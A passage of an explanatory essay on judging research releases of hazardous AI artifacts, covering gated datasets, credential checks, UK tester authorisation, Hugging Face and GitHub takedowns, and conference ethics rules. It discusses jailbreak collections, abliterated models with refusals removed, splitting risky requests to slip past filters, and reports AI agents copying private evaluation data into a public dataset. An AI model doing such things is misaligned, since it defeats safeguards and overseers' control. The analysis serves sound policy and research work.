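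An ORCID iD alone is therefore enough, although anyone can register for one. It helps distinguish researchers who share a name, but it isn't evidence that they are honest. The form also has no question about how the applicant plans to use the data. Even if Chu and colleagues check every request carefully, they can't compare a project with the file's contents without asking for more information.

The agreement forbids commercial use, harmful use and redistribution without permission. That may deter someone with a job or reputation to lose, but it does little to stop a person who gave a false name.

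Even with a strict gate, one approved applicant can post the file on another site, where misusers can download it while honest researchers still have to fill in the form. Files can also leak without an approved applicant's help. Heldt and colleagues report that during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset.

Stolen and borrowed credentials are harder to detect. An email check shows only that the applicant can read messages sent to an address. A criminal may have bought the password, a student may have lent it to a friend, and a former employee may still have an active account. Asking a named supervisor to confirm the project would catch some of these cases, but it takes time.

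The person reviewing access requests often lacks time. If 2,000 people apply and each check takes 15 minutes, the reviewer needs 500 hours, or more than 12 weeks of full-time work. A doctoral student who maintains a dataset alone will probably approve nearly everyone or stop answering. Conferences have a similar problem with papers. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, argue that reviewers' capacity and expertise can't grow as fast as submissions. Conference reviewers have a whole paper to read, though, while someone checking access requests may have only a name and an email address.

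In the fraud example, an ineffective gate is a reason to release less of the data, though releasers sometimes treat it as a reason to publish openly. The gate was supposed to prevent 85% of the harm of open release, leaving $60,000 of added fraud. If it prevents only half, it leaves $200,000, and the net benefit of the gated dataset falls to $800,000, which is less than the $880,000 from publishing only the requests and labels. Gating the full dataset is the best choice only if the gate prevents at least 70% of the harm.

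Someone judging a release that requires approval for access can ask who checks the requests, how long each check takes and how many applicants have been refused. If the releaser has approved all 2,000 requests, for example, the checks are probably a formality. They can also search for copies elsewhere, since requiring approval adds little protection if the same file is already freely available.

### Hosted access and verified credentials

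With hosted access, the releaser runs the model and researchers send it requests over the internet. The releaser can limit what users do, keep records and close accounts after abuse. This is enough for many tests of a model's behaviour, such as checking whether a filter catches its harmful answers. It wouldn't have been enough for the 2024 discovery about refusal, which required access to the models' internal activity. The releaser also has to pay for the computers and keep the same version running so that researchers can repeat old experiments exactly.

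Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes a way to decide who may get which answers from a hosted model, because the same question can be harmless from a virologist and dangerous from someone planning an attack. Today's safeguards mostly have to infer who is asking from the text of the request, and a user can easily invent a reassuring story.

Wybitul would sort the model's answers into risk categories and check whether the user holds the credential each one requires. In the simplest version, everyday subjects would need no credential, but advanced biological engineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity would require proof that the user belongs to an institution. An outside company would verify the user's work email and ask an authorised representative of the institution to confirm the affiliation. The model would still refuse clearly harmful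 requests from everyone.

The confirmation step would make a gate like JailbreakQR's much stronger, and the outside company would do some of the checking for the researcher. But Wybitul's proposal applies to answers from a hosted model. Once someone downloads the model or the dataset, no system checks the user's credentials before each later use.

The proposal also depends on software that can recognise risky answers. Existing filters could do part of this, but Wybitul worries that a capable model could produce text that a weaker filter can't interpret. The suggested alternative is to train the model so that its specialist knowledge sits in a small separate module, and to monitor when that module switches on. Researchers have made such modules in smaller models, but they haven't shown that the method works for this purpose in large ones.

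If the software wrongly labels an ordinary chemistry question as risky, a schoolteacher gets a refusal. When the software is unsure, Wybitul would let the answer through and keep a record for later review. This is convenient for honest users, but an attacker could split a dangerous task into many questions that each look borderline. Wybitul presents the system as a defence against this tactic, so its success would depend heavily on where the developer sets the threshold.

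Wybitul acknowledges that credentials would reduce privacy and make access unequal. Affiliation is only a rough guide to purpose, since an independent researcher may be unable to get a credential while a dishonest university employee would get one easily. Wybitul also doesn't discuss people logging in with someone else's credentials, although the records of each account's use might help to detect this.

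### When full release passes the test

Full release has benefits that gated access cannot provide. Independent researchers can use the file without finding a sponsor, and a company can test its product without telling a competitor. The file can also remain available after the releaser loses interest in it. These benefits often outweigh the added risk when the file can do little harm, as with a list of failed jailbreaks or a collection of requests for insulting poems.

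The test is harder to pass for a file that contains working attacks. The releaser should be able to explain whom restricted access would exclude and why their work matters enough to justify the extra harm from full release. The principle that science should be open, though good, applies equally to every file, so it can't show that this one needs full release. Even USENIX, which normally requires authors to share their artifacts, accepts adversarial risk as a reason to withhold one.

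### Authorised testers in Britain

A government can also decide in advance who may do hazardous research, instead of relying on researchers' own descriptions of their purpose. Britain is setting up such a scheme for testing whether AI models can produce child sexual abuse images and certain other illegal material. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, explains that the scheme is meant to help because a company that tested whether its model could make such images risked committing a crime if the test succeeded. Developers therefore couldn't reliably tell when their safeguards had failed.

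Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows ministers to create a legal defence for testers they authorise. Testers could investigate whether someone made a tool to produce prohibited material, or whether an ordinary tool can produce it. The defence can also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent. According to the government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the testers could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child abuse images from the internet.

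Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees for it, and suspend or withdraw it. They can also make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. The Scottish Parliament's *Third supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum for the Crime and Policing Bill* records the British government's view that the sensitivity of the material and the seriousness of the offences may require such a penalty, though ministers were still exploring alternatives. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that a group of experts will work on preventing leaks and protecting the testers' wellbeing.

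Under the same Act, making, possessing or supplying a tool designed to produce child abuse images is an offence punishable by up to five years in prison. A defendant can argue that the purpose was to prevent, detect or investigate crime, but would have to prove this in court. An authorised tester would have permission before starting. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet says the testing defence could let approved organisations possess such a tool to find out what it can do.

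The scheme does not seem to be operating yet. The power to create it came into force on 29 June 2026, but the defence requires regulations approved by Parliament, and ministers do not appear to have made any by early December. The new offence was not in force in August either. Until the regulations exist, a company or charity can't rely on this defence, however good its reasons for testing.

The scheme will have limits even when it starts. The Act permits testing but doesn't require it. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners said more was needed when the plan was announced. Small research groups may struggle with the fees and conditions. The defence also covers only listed offences involving obscene, intimate or abusive material, so it wouldn't protect someone who builds a program to attack networks.

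The scheme separates testing from publication, which is its most useful feature for a judge. An approved charity could examine a dangerous image generator and report its findings to the developer without putting the tool online. Someone who uploaded the same tool for anyone to download would struggle to describe that as testing, even with an authorisation.

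## How model and code hubs have ruled

Hub moderators decide many cases that never reach a court or a minister, often within days and without publishing their reasons. Gorwa and Veale distinguish three grounds on which moderators can act against a model: the use its uploader intended, misuse that has already happened, and misuse that is likely. Intended use is the easiest to check, because the title and description usually reveal it. Moderators have to follow events outside the site to identify past misuse, and they have to forecast likely misuse. A hub can rule on any of these grounds without asking whether researchers need the file.

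### GPT-4chan

On 3 June 2022, Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released a video about a language model he called GPT-4chan. He had further trained GPT-J, an open model from EleutherAI, on 134.5 million posts from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where many users express racist and antisemitic views. *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (Mellor, 2022) recounts that he then had bots running the model post on the same board. They wrote 15,000 posts in one day and 30,000 in all, and nobody told the board's users that a machine was writing them.

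Kilcher uploaded the model to Hugging Face with a description that warned of hate speech and advised against using the model in the real world without strict limits. He kept the code for the bots private. According to The Gradient, an online AI magazine, he had contacted Hugging Face before the release, but the site's gating feature wasn't ready. The company had no content policy for such a case, only terms of service that let it remove anything it had a concern about.

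Much of the argument took place on the model's public page. In *Decision to Post*, a user called KCramer could understand training such a model and testing it, but not letting it write 30,000 unfiltered posts. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, also saw nothing wrong with making and testing the model, but her main concern was that anyone could download it. She proposed controlled access like that used for sensitive medical datasets, where researchers describe their project and sign an agreement. One of the datasets she mentioned also requires a course in research ethics. She wanted Hugging Face to use a similar system for later models that could cause harm.

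Kilcher replied that the hub only stored the files and had nothing to do with the experiment. He asked for a concrete harm that GPT-4chan had made possible and that older free models, or a simple list of swear words, could not have caused. He was right to ask for a comparison with what was already available. But the model had been online for only a few days, so the lack of documented harm proved little. Anyone starting from GPT-J would also have had to train it on the forum posts, and The Gradient points out that Kilcher had saved them that work.

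Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, then announced that the company would keep the files online if the model's page and the video warned clearly about the model's problems and the feature that let visitors try it in a browser was switched off. He said the model showed what training on such data produces and how the result compares with GPT-3. He also said it drew attention to the risks of such models, exposed weaknesses in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and might help researchers study extremist text already in the training data of large models.

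Few hubs have explained a ruling so fully, but these reasons support making the model more than they support letting anyone download it. Kilcher had already published the test results, the video had drawn plenty of attention, and the forum posts were available as a dataset. Other researchers did need the model to repeat the tests, and Kilcher gave reproducibility as his reason for posting it, according to Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022), though he also called the project a prank. But researchers could have repeated the tests just as well after applying for access.

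The research benefit was also smaller than it looked. GPT-4chan scored slightly higher than GPT-3 and GPT-J on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, but all three did worse than random guessing. The Gradient concludes that the extra training probably just made the model's answers more random. It accepts that the model could help people build hate-speech detectors, but lists four earlier projects that generated hate speech for this purpose without releasing a model trained to produce it.

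Other users objected that switching off the browser feature dealt with the smaller risk. Someone typing into a web page can produce a few posts, whereas someone who downloads the model can automate thousands, as Kilcher had just done. These users asked Hugging Face to take the files down until it had finished the gate Delangue said was coming. Hugging Face left them up and rushed out a first version of the gate on 7 June. Soon afterwards, the company blocked all downloads. By then, people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere.

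Hugging Face judged the experiment separately from the files. Delangue called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" and said the company would probably have tried to talk Kilcher out of it. But the bots had posted on 4chan, where Hugging Face had no authority. It could rule only on the model, and at first it let people keep downloading it. Later that month, hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed a statement whose title condemned the model's deployment. Someone judging the release could fully agree with such a statement and still think that hate-speech researchers should be able to get the file.

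The experiment was still evidence about the files, because it proved that one person could flood a forum with the model's output. The notice that replaced the files mentions the model's "research scope" and describes it as misuse to generate hate speech, spam or harassment on sites that prohibit bots. It doesn't explain why the gate was not enough. A full block also shut out the researchers whose work had been Delangue's reason for keeping the model. Oakden-Rayner's proposal would have served them better, although by June 7 no restriction on Hugging Face could recall the copies.

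### Hugging Face's written policy

Hugging Face wrote its first content policy after this dispute. The August 2022 version had clear guidelines for comments but left decisions about models and datasets to public discussion. In June 2023 the company adopted one set of rules for all content. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) describes consent as a core value, both in what users see and in how content represents people.

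The 2023 policy listed restricted content, including malware, scams and anything that promotes weapons development. The list had no exception for research. For cases that called for milder measures, such as limits on access, staff would consider where an artifact came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it. Gorwa and Veale note that the list mixes grounds for restriction. Some entries depend on the content's intended purpose and others on harm that has occurred, while the word "promotes" seems to cover both.

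The current version of Hugging Face's content policy is dated April 2025. ConductAtlas, an archive of company policies, last captured it on 21 October 2026 and has recorded no change (*Hugging Face Content Policy*). The clause on systems intrusion, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*, prohibits "content designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. Hugging Face can immediately remove content or close accounts for clear violations. Users who disagree can complain to the company or go to a certified dispute settlement body.

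It is hard to tell whether this clause covers uncensored models. A model that answers everything will write malware if asked, but that doesn't mean its maker designed it to break into computers. The part about generating malicious code could cover it, depending on how broadly moderators read the words. The broadest reading would also cover many ordinary models, since GLM-5.3 could write working exploits before anyone removed its refusals, while the narrowest would cover only models built for attacks. The International AI Safety Report, as NPR summarises it, is similarly narrow in saying that hubs can limit access to models specifically trained for "harmful purposes". Removing a model's refusals makes it more dangerous but doesn't necessarily involve training it for any purpose.

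Moderators can sometimes avoid the question of harm, because the policy also restricts content that breaches an applicable licence. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that apparently let users make audio of Xi Jinping singing. Its staff cited the licence of the model's underlying software, which prohibits political activities. As Gorwa and Veale observe, many legal systems would treat such audio as legitimate satire. If a hub removes a stripped model on licensing grounds, the removal likewise doesn't show whether the research claim was good.

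Hugging Face's policy also lets the company act against unlisted types of content if advances in AI create new risks, as ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* explains. The company can therefore remove almost any hazardous artifact, but an uploader can't tell in advance from the written rules whether a research justification will make a difference.

### The October 2026 takedown

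In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose title described it as "abliterated for offensive cyber". The label seems to have been the reason, because the same uploader's more neutrally titled version stayed up, although the uploader claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests, as Stokel-Walker reports. An "unrestricted" version of another powerful model, Kimi K3.1, was also still available from that account in November.

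But other uploaders' models stayed up even though they also advertised offensive uses. One, a GLM-5.3 derivative, was described as built for offensive cybersecurity. Its creators said it had produced working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record what someone types) in tests.

| Model | Advertised for offensive cyber use | Conditions before download | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
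| Abliterated GLM-5.3 | Yes, in the title | Not reported | Removed |
| The same uploader's other abliterated GLM-5.3 | No | Yes | Available |
| Another uploader's GLM-5.3 derivative | Yes, in the description | Not reported | Available |
| Several models based on other systems | Yes | Not reported | Available |

The first two rows fit the idea that the label was decisive, but they don't prove it, because the available model also required users to accept conditions, and that requirement could explain the difference just as well. The third row is evidence against a consistent rule based on labels, because that model has the same origin and is advertised just as explicitly.

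The label may have mattered less directly. Hugging Face relies partly on user reports, and a title like that is likely to attract them. The title also makes it easy for a moderator to show that the model falls under the ban on content designed for unauthorised access. This would explain why one advertised model disappeared while others that nobody had reported remained. That is the most plausible explanation, but still a guess. The company may have received a complaint about something else, or its moderators may not have reached the other models yet.

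Because Hugging Face didn't explain the removal, nobody outside the company knows which clause it applied, whether anyone tested the model, or whether the uploader offered a research justification. The removal shows that the company will sometimes act against a model advertised for attacks, but not that moderators weighed research use and found it insufficient.

The label "offensive security" is also weaker evidence of bad intent than it seems, because it is the ordinary name for penetration testers' work. The company has had reason to care about defenders too since its own break-in in July. To tell testing from misuse, a moderator could ask the uploader what the stripped model does for a tester that an ordinary one doesn't.

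### Likeness models with blank names

In another case, Civitai users moved more than 5,000 image models of real people to Hugging Face after Civitai banned such models. 404 Media found that the uploaders had given them names such as "Test model" and left out whom they depicted. Visitors to a model's page could not tell what it was for, and searching the site for a celebrity's name didn't bring it up. The move's organisers kept an index on a separate website that matched the files to the names of the people depicted.

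The reporter could identify the files only because two researchers at the University of Zurich, Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, had kept records of the models Civitai deleted. Their spreadsheet included each file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents. Identical files have the same hash even if their titles differ, so a hub with such a list could search for exact copies without relying on uploaders' descriptions.

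Hugging Face didn't answer 404 Media's questions about whether it would moderate the models. Its policy prohibits sexual content created without explicit consent, but doesn't explicitly ban models that reproduce a real person's likeness. Such models can also make harmless pictures. A few of the models depicted Vladimir Putin, whom people might want to mock. But most depicted female celebrities, and 404 Media had previously documented people using models from Civitai to make sexual images without the subjects' consent.

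The uploaders said they were preserving an archive, so this isn't a false research claim, but it confirms that a neutral title is weak evidence of purpose. The best evidence was in the index on the other website. Someone who judged the files only by their pages would have treated them more leniently than the explicitly titled GLM-5.3 model, even though the uploaders had made an effort to hide what the files were.

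### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

GitHub faced a similar dispute over attack code in 2021, before language models could write much of it. On 2 March, Microsoft announced that Chinese hackers were exploiting four previously unknown flaws in Exchange, its email server software. Hackers broke into at least 30,000 servers in the United States alone. About a week later, independent researcher Nguyen Jang posted code on GitHub that combined two of the flaws into an attack. Vice's *Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on GitHub* reports that GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed the code within hours.

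Jang said the code was meant to warn organisations to install Microsoft's patch and to help researchers study the flaws. The code needed some changes, and three security researchers confirmed that it worked once they had made them. Jang accepted the removal. GitHub's spokesperson acknowledged that such code has educational and research value, but said Jang's code broke a rule against active exploits because attackers were already using a recently disclosed flaw.

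Other security professionals disagreed about whether removal helped. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, argued that published attack code gives organisations a reason to install patches, according to CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher’s Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate*. Others replied that small organisations often can't patch quickly. Matt Graeber of Red Canary suggested that researchers study an exploit privately and publish advice for defenders instead. In Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities*, the researcher Marcus Hutchins dismissed the point that a patch already existed, because more than 50,000 servers still lacked it.

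Tenable, a security company, made the strongest case against removal in *GitHub’s Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community*. It argued that removal kept the code from defenders who needed to analyse it while attackers continued to break into servers. If every serious criminal group already had a working attack, removal mostly hurt defenders, but if many groups were still trying to build one, even a few days' delay could have protected thousands of servers. Neither side produced figures on how many groups had a working attack.

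Some critics suspected GitHub of protecting its owner and alleged, according to SecurityWeek, that it had left similar exploits against other companies' software online. Other experts pointed out that GitHub had removed exploits for other vendors' products too, so ownership alone doesn't explain the decision. Still, a hub with a stake in the affected product has more reason than most to publish its rule before it needs to use it.

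### The presumption of good intent

In April 2021, GitHub asked for comments on a draft policy. Hanley (2021), in *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware*, wanted to separate actively harmful content from "at-rest code", meaning code kept in a repository for people to study. But the draft prohibited malware and exploits "in support of ongoing and active attacks that are causing harm". Robert Graham, a security researcher, objected that hackers' attacks already downloaded his code automatically, so it would break the rule through no fault of his.

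Others worried about well-known testing tools that criminals also use every day. Hanley, GitHub's security chief, replied in the public discussion that vollmera (2021) had opened on the company's behalf. GitHub wanted to stop people from using the platform itself to carry out attacks, Hanley wrote, for example by creating a repository to deliver malware to a particular victim. Hanley added that the company did not want to "adjudicate intent" or settle every question about the abuse of dual-use projects.

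GitHub's final policy, announced in June in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021), explicitly permits dual-use security research. GitHub still assumes that people who post such projects have good intentions. It prohibits content that directly supports unlawful attacks causing technical harm, such as downtime or data loss, if the content had no dual-use purpose before the abuse began. A researcher who posts a dual-use exploit therefore doesn't violate the policy if a criminal later uses it.

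GitHub can still restrict a dual-use project in rare cases of very widespread abuse, when attackers are using the site to distribute the code during an attack. It prefers to require users to log in, which is a small obstacle for a researcher but can stop malware that automatically fetches the code onto thousands of infected machines. GitHub removes the project only as a last resort. It contacts the owner where possible, allows appeals, and aims to make restrictions temporary. It doesn't try to purge every copy from the site.

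Temporary restrictions make sense for flaws that people are fixing. Suppose 50,000 servers lack a patch, and each day administrators fix a tenth of those that remain. After two weeks, about 11,400 are still exposed. Restoring the code then puts less than a quarter as many servers at risk as it would have on the first day, and researchers can still learn from it.

It isn't clear that GitHub could remove Jang's code under the new rules. Attackers were exploiting Exchange servers on a huge scale, but there is no mention in the reports of anyone using GitHub to deliver the attack. If attackers had used GitHub that way, GitHub could have removed the code even under the narrower policy, because Jang posted it as a gist, a simple format for sharing snippets that GitHub can't put behind a login.

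The presumption is limited as a precedent because it mostly spares GitHub from having to check uploaders' research claims. An attack program's presence on GitHub is therefore no evidence that anyone there found its research purpose convincing. GitHub recommends a warning about harmful content and a contact for abuse reports but requires neither, partly because commenters feared that compulsory contacts would expose anonymous researchers. The exploit policy also offers little help with a jailbreak collection used for fraud, because it deals with technical harm.

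GitHub examines purpose more closely for other kinds of content, using the contextual factors in its synthetic media rules. Two older cases show how a program's design can affect the ruling. In 2018, GitHub apparently required users to log in to download a face-swapping program, and it lifted the restriction the next year. The program's makers prohibited unethical uses, and people could use it for satire as well as abuse. In 2019, GitHub quickly removed copies of DeepNude, a program that generated fake nude images and worked only on pictures of women. Gorwa and Veale report that GitHub based that decision on its ban on sexually obscene content, so it did not need to consider research.

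### Why npm is different

GitHub also runs npm, a registry from which programmers install packages of JavaScript code. GitHub's exploit policy describes npm as a place mainly for installing and running code, "and not for research". People can read attack code in an ordinary repository without running it. But a programmer who installs one npm package often gets dozens of others that it depends on, without reading any of them, and some packages can run code during installation. Even a harmless demonstration can therefore run on the computers of people who never agreed to take part.

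During the 2021 consultation, somebody asked whether this would prevent research on dependency confusion, an attack that tricks a company's software into installing a stranger's package instead of its own. GitHub replied that it would actively remove such packages to protect users, even when researchers had posted them, and that researchers shouldn't expect a demonstration to stay up for long. It planned to extend its bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting flaws, so that researchers could report weaknesses in npm without leaving live examples in the registry.

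The rule allows some security tools. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (July 2026) announced that npm would automatically scan packages for malware before making them available. Some legitimate packages resemble malware, so their publishers must now declare them as dual-use. npm blocks undeclared ones by default, and publishers can appeal a block.

Such a declaration is in at least one way better evidence of a research purpose than "for research purposes only", because someone who hopes to infect programmers unnoticed would prefer not to mark the package as dangerous. But someone openly selling an attack tool to criminals loses nothing by declaring the danger, so the declaration doesn't prove a research purpose. Its main value is as a warning to people who might install the package.

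### The rulings compared

A releaser who cites one of these rulings as precedent should be able to show that the hub considered research use. Hugging Face considered it in detail only when it first decided to keep GPT-4chan, and even then it didn't ask whether researchers needed an open download. In the Exchange case, GitHub acknowledged the general value of exploit code but removed the exploit because attacks were under way. In the other cases, the hubs didn't mention research use, and they may have reviewed it carefully in private or not at all.

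| Artifact | Stated purpose | Ruling | Reason given | Research use examined? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan, first decision | A prank, with a model others could use to reproduce the tests | Kept, with warnings and no browser feature | Useful for studying such models and testing benchmarks | Yes, but not the need for open download |
| GPT-4chan, final decision | The same | Gated, then blocked | Notice about harmful use on sites that prohibit bots | Notice mentions "research scope" only |
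| Xi Jinping singing model | Not reported | Removed | Licence prohibited political activities | No sign of it |
| GLM-5.3 version labelled for attacks | Offensive cyber use | Removed | None | Unknown |
| Similarly advertised models | Offensive cyber use | Still available in November 2026 | None | Unknown |
| Re-uploaded likeness models | None on their pages; an archive, according to the organisers | Still available when 404 Media reported | None | Unknown; no research claim reported |
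| Exchange exploit | To warn organisations and help researchers | Removed | Attackers were exploiting a recently disclosed flaw | General value acknowledged |
| Copies of DeepNude | Not reported | Removed | Ban on sexually obscene content | No sign of it |

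## How conferences and journals have ruled

Peer reviewers can examine a research claim more closely than a hub's moderators can, because they have the paper as well as the file. But the rules at the leading security conferences favour release. USENIX Security makes authors justify withholding a hazardous artifact, whereas the necessity test makes them justify releasing it more widely than the research requires.

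### The USENIX Security rules

USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) set the rules for the conference held in Baltimore in August 2026. Authors with a hazardous artifact had to go through six steps:

1. A week before the deadline, they registered the paper. They also had to attest that they believed the research was ethical and that their plans for after publication were too.
2. With the paper, they submitted an appendix of up to one page called "Ethical Considerations". The chairs could reject a paper without review if this appendix was missing, inadequate or wrongly titled.
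3. In the appendix, they explained why they had decided to do the research and, separately, why they had decided to publish it.
4. In a second appendix, "Open Science", they listed every artifact that reviewers needed to evaluate the paper and explained how to get it. They had to give a reason for anything they withheld.
5. Reviewers judged that reason. If they disagreed with it, the authors had to share the artifact or lose the paper.
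6. After conditional acceptance, a separate committee checked that the promised artifacts were public and matched the ones submitted.

The ethics appendix had to cover everyone the work might affect, including companies, the public and the researchers themselves. Authors described how the research and its publication could affect each group, what they had done to reduce the harm, and what harm remained. Approval from a university ethics board was not enough, because USENIX doesn't expect such boards to understand computer security well. Authors also couldn't just point to similar published work, because USENIX reasons that an action whose benefits once outweighed its harms may no longer do so after the technology has changed. Pointing out that other people had released uncensored models would therefore have been a weak argument, even if reviewers had approved of the earlier releases.

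Separating the two decisions is useful because one can be justified when the other is not. A team that builds an attack program and tests it on an isolated network may have an excellent reason to run the experiment but no good reason to give the program to strangers. Under the guidelines, researchers and reviewers should accept that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to do the research, or not to publish it. If two ethical principles support different decisions, the authors must explain why they followed one over the other.

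USENIX gave three examples of reasons for withholding an artifact: a licence that forbids sharing, possible harm to the people studied, and the risk that attackers would use an adversarial method before anyone had deployed defences. The last reason fits a jailbreak of a closed model better than an uncensored model, because there may never be a defence against the uncensored model. Researchers who built such a model could argue that this strengthens the case for withholding it, but they would have to persuade the reviewers.

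USENIX, in its separate instructions for artifacts, adds unpatched exploits as an example of files that authors may be unable to share. Authors who withhold one file must still publish the rest. For sensitive files, USENIX recommends restricted access on an archive such as Zenodo, where researchers can ask the authors for access. Authors who also restrict harmless files can lose their paper's acceptance.

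The same instructions weaken the common argument that artifacts must be released openly so that others can reproduce the results. Authors who can't publish a file can still ask the artifact committee to run it confidentially and confirm the findings. At least two members examine each artifact, and they may not keep any part of it afterwards. Far fewer researchers can test the program this way than if it were public, but the findings still get an independent check.

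USENIX accepts only hosts that offer permanent storage, which excludes GitHub pages and personal websites. Permanence helps reproducibility, but it could make the mistaken release of a hazardous artifact worse. Authors who later regret publishing a scam dataset, for example, would find it harder to remove. They should settle any doubts about release before the committee's check.

Reviewers also have little time to negotiate a safer release. The 2026 conference dropped major revisions and allowed at most two weeks for supervised changes. Authors could remove a model's harmful replies from a dataset in that time but would struggle to set up a system to vet applicants.

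USENIX expected authors to report vulnerabilities to the responsible party as soon as they discovered them, and to state in the paper whom they had told and what happened. Reviewers could reject a paper if its authors had not reported a vulnerability before submission and had no convincing reason for the delay. The call for papers lists jailbreaks among the attacks it covers but doesn't specify whether bypassing a model's refusals counts as a vulnerability. A reviewer could reasonably treat it as one if the provider can fix it.

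USENIX is still open to attack research. To help authors choose a topic area, its 2026 call for papers cites PentestGPT, a program for automated penetration testing whose paper the conference accepted in 2024. But a public download accompanying a USENIX paper doesn't show that reviewers thought the research needed open release, because sharing is the default there.

### IEEE S&P, CCS and NDSS

Happe and Cito compared the ethics rules of USENIX with the 2026 rules of the other three leading security conferences: the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). In the table, "conditional" means that the conference encourages an item or requires it only for some papers.

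| Item | USENIX | S&P | CCS | NDSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ethics section | Required | Required | Conditional | Conditional |
| Analysis of benefits and harms | Required | Conditional | Conditional | Required |
| Steps to reduce harm | Required | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Discussion of dual use | Conditional | Not listed | Conditional | Not listed |
| Coordinated disclosure | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
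| Can reject for non-compliance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No conference in the table requires every author to discuss dual use. NDSS comes close by requiring authors, more generally, to "proactively anticipate and address potential negative consequences" of doing and publishing their research.

CCS requires an ethics section only if a paper raises ethical concerns, and gives human subjects, user data and the analysis of real-world vulnerabilities as examples. A jailbreak collection tested on a private copy of an open-weight model involves none of these, so its authors might wrongly conclude that they can omit the section. CCS refers authors to the USENIX policy for detailed guidance.

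ACM CCS is almost as strict as USENIX about artifacts. Every paper needs an "Open Science" appendix that justifies anything withheld, and the risk of releasing adversarial methods prematurely is an acceptable reason. CCS also encourages authors who can't share everything to provide partial, synthetic or redacted versions that still let reviewers assess the method. Researchers with a red-team dataset therefore have an option between publishing the whole file and publishing nothing.

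### What 54 papers on attack programs reported

Happe and Cito's audit shows what researchers did before most of these rules applied. In June 2026 they searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and found 215 candidates, of which 35 met their criteria. Many papers in the field exist only as preprints, so they also checked 186 works that cite either of two influential early papers, and added 19 of them. Each of the 54 papers had to present a program in which a language model chooses and carries out attacks, and report test results. They excluded benchmarks and programs that only write exploits.

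One of the two early papers describes PentestGPT, and the other is by Happe and Cito themselves. They report that both used prompts designed to stop the model from refusing, so their criticism also applies to their own work.

Happe and Cito assessed each paper on eleven dimensions. They derived ten from the Menlo principles and the conferences' 2026 rules, and added one on future models themselves. Happe scored the papers, two language models scored them again using the same instructions, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement.

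| Dimension | Full marks | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics statement | 37% had a separate section | 31% discussed ethics elsewhere |
| People affected and benefits | 56% named at least two groups | 44% named one |
| Weighing benefits and harms | 7% weighed them and stated a decision | 37% only mentioned both |
| Dual use | 35% gave a concrete example or impact | 22% only mentioned it |
| Future models | 4% considered added harm | 13% considered only benefits |
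| Safety of the experiment | 33% described two or more controls | 57% described one |
| Ethics board | None reported a full review | 2% reported a screening; 17% lacked a review that seemed relevant |
| Disclosure of new vulnerabilities | 2% (one paper) told the vendor | Not applicable to the rest |
| Disclosure of bypassed safeguards | None told the provider | 17% bypassed safeguards without reporting it; 6% chose models with weaker ones |
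| Release conditions | 7% withheld or gated the code for security reasons | 39% published code; 11% published only offensive prompts; 43% didn't say |
| Advice for defenders | 7% gave advice specific to language models | 24% gave general advice |

Of the 54 papers, 57% recognised dual use, but only eight (15%) reported a concrete measure against misuse. Four of those eight reported withholding the program or restricting access to it for security reasons. The other four gave defenders specific advice but also released their code or prompts. In total, 27 of the 54 papers made code or offensive prompts available to anyone.

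Authors who released their code or prompts were more likely to mention dual use than those who didn't (70% against 44%). With only 27 papers in each group, the difference could be chance, but it doesn't suggest that authors who recognise a danger withhold their code or prompts. A reviewer who finds a thoughtful paragraph on misuse should still check what the authors plan to upload.

Researchers' silence about bypassed safeguards is unlikely to come from not knowing whom to tell. The researchers behind three papers did contact a model's provider, but about dangerous abilities they had observed in the model.

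Happe and Cito doubt that the new rules will close the gap between recognising dual use and acting on it. Authors can satisfy most of the rules just by describing their work, and the others often don't apply. An experiment on an isolated network with no human participants rarely needs an ethics board, and a program that repeats known attacks reveals no new vulnerability to disclose. Happe and Cito want conferences to ask explicitly about release conditions and help for defenders.

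The prediction is plausible for the ethics sections, but the rules on artifacts could have a larger effect. In the audit, 23 papers did not state whether the program was available. USENIX would have required the researchers to share it or persuade reviewers that they had a good reason not to. Such a rule would lead to more explicit justifications for withholding programs, and probably to more public attack programs.

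The audit covers only what papers report, so Happe and Cito describe missing information as a gap in reporting and don't accuse anyone of misconduct. Their results are a baseline for judging the 2026 rules later, but they can't show whether the rules work.

### How often NeurIPS rejects a paper on ethical grounds

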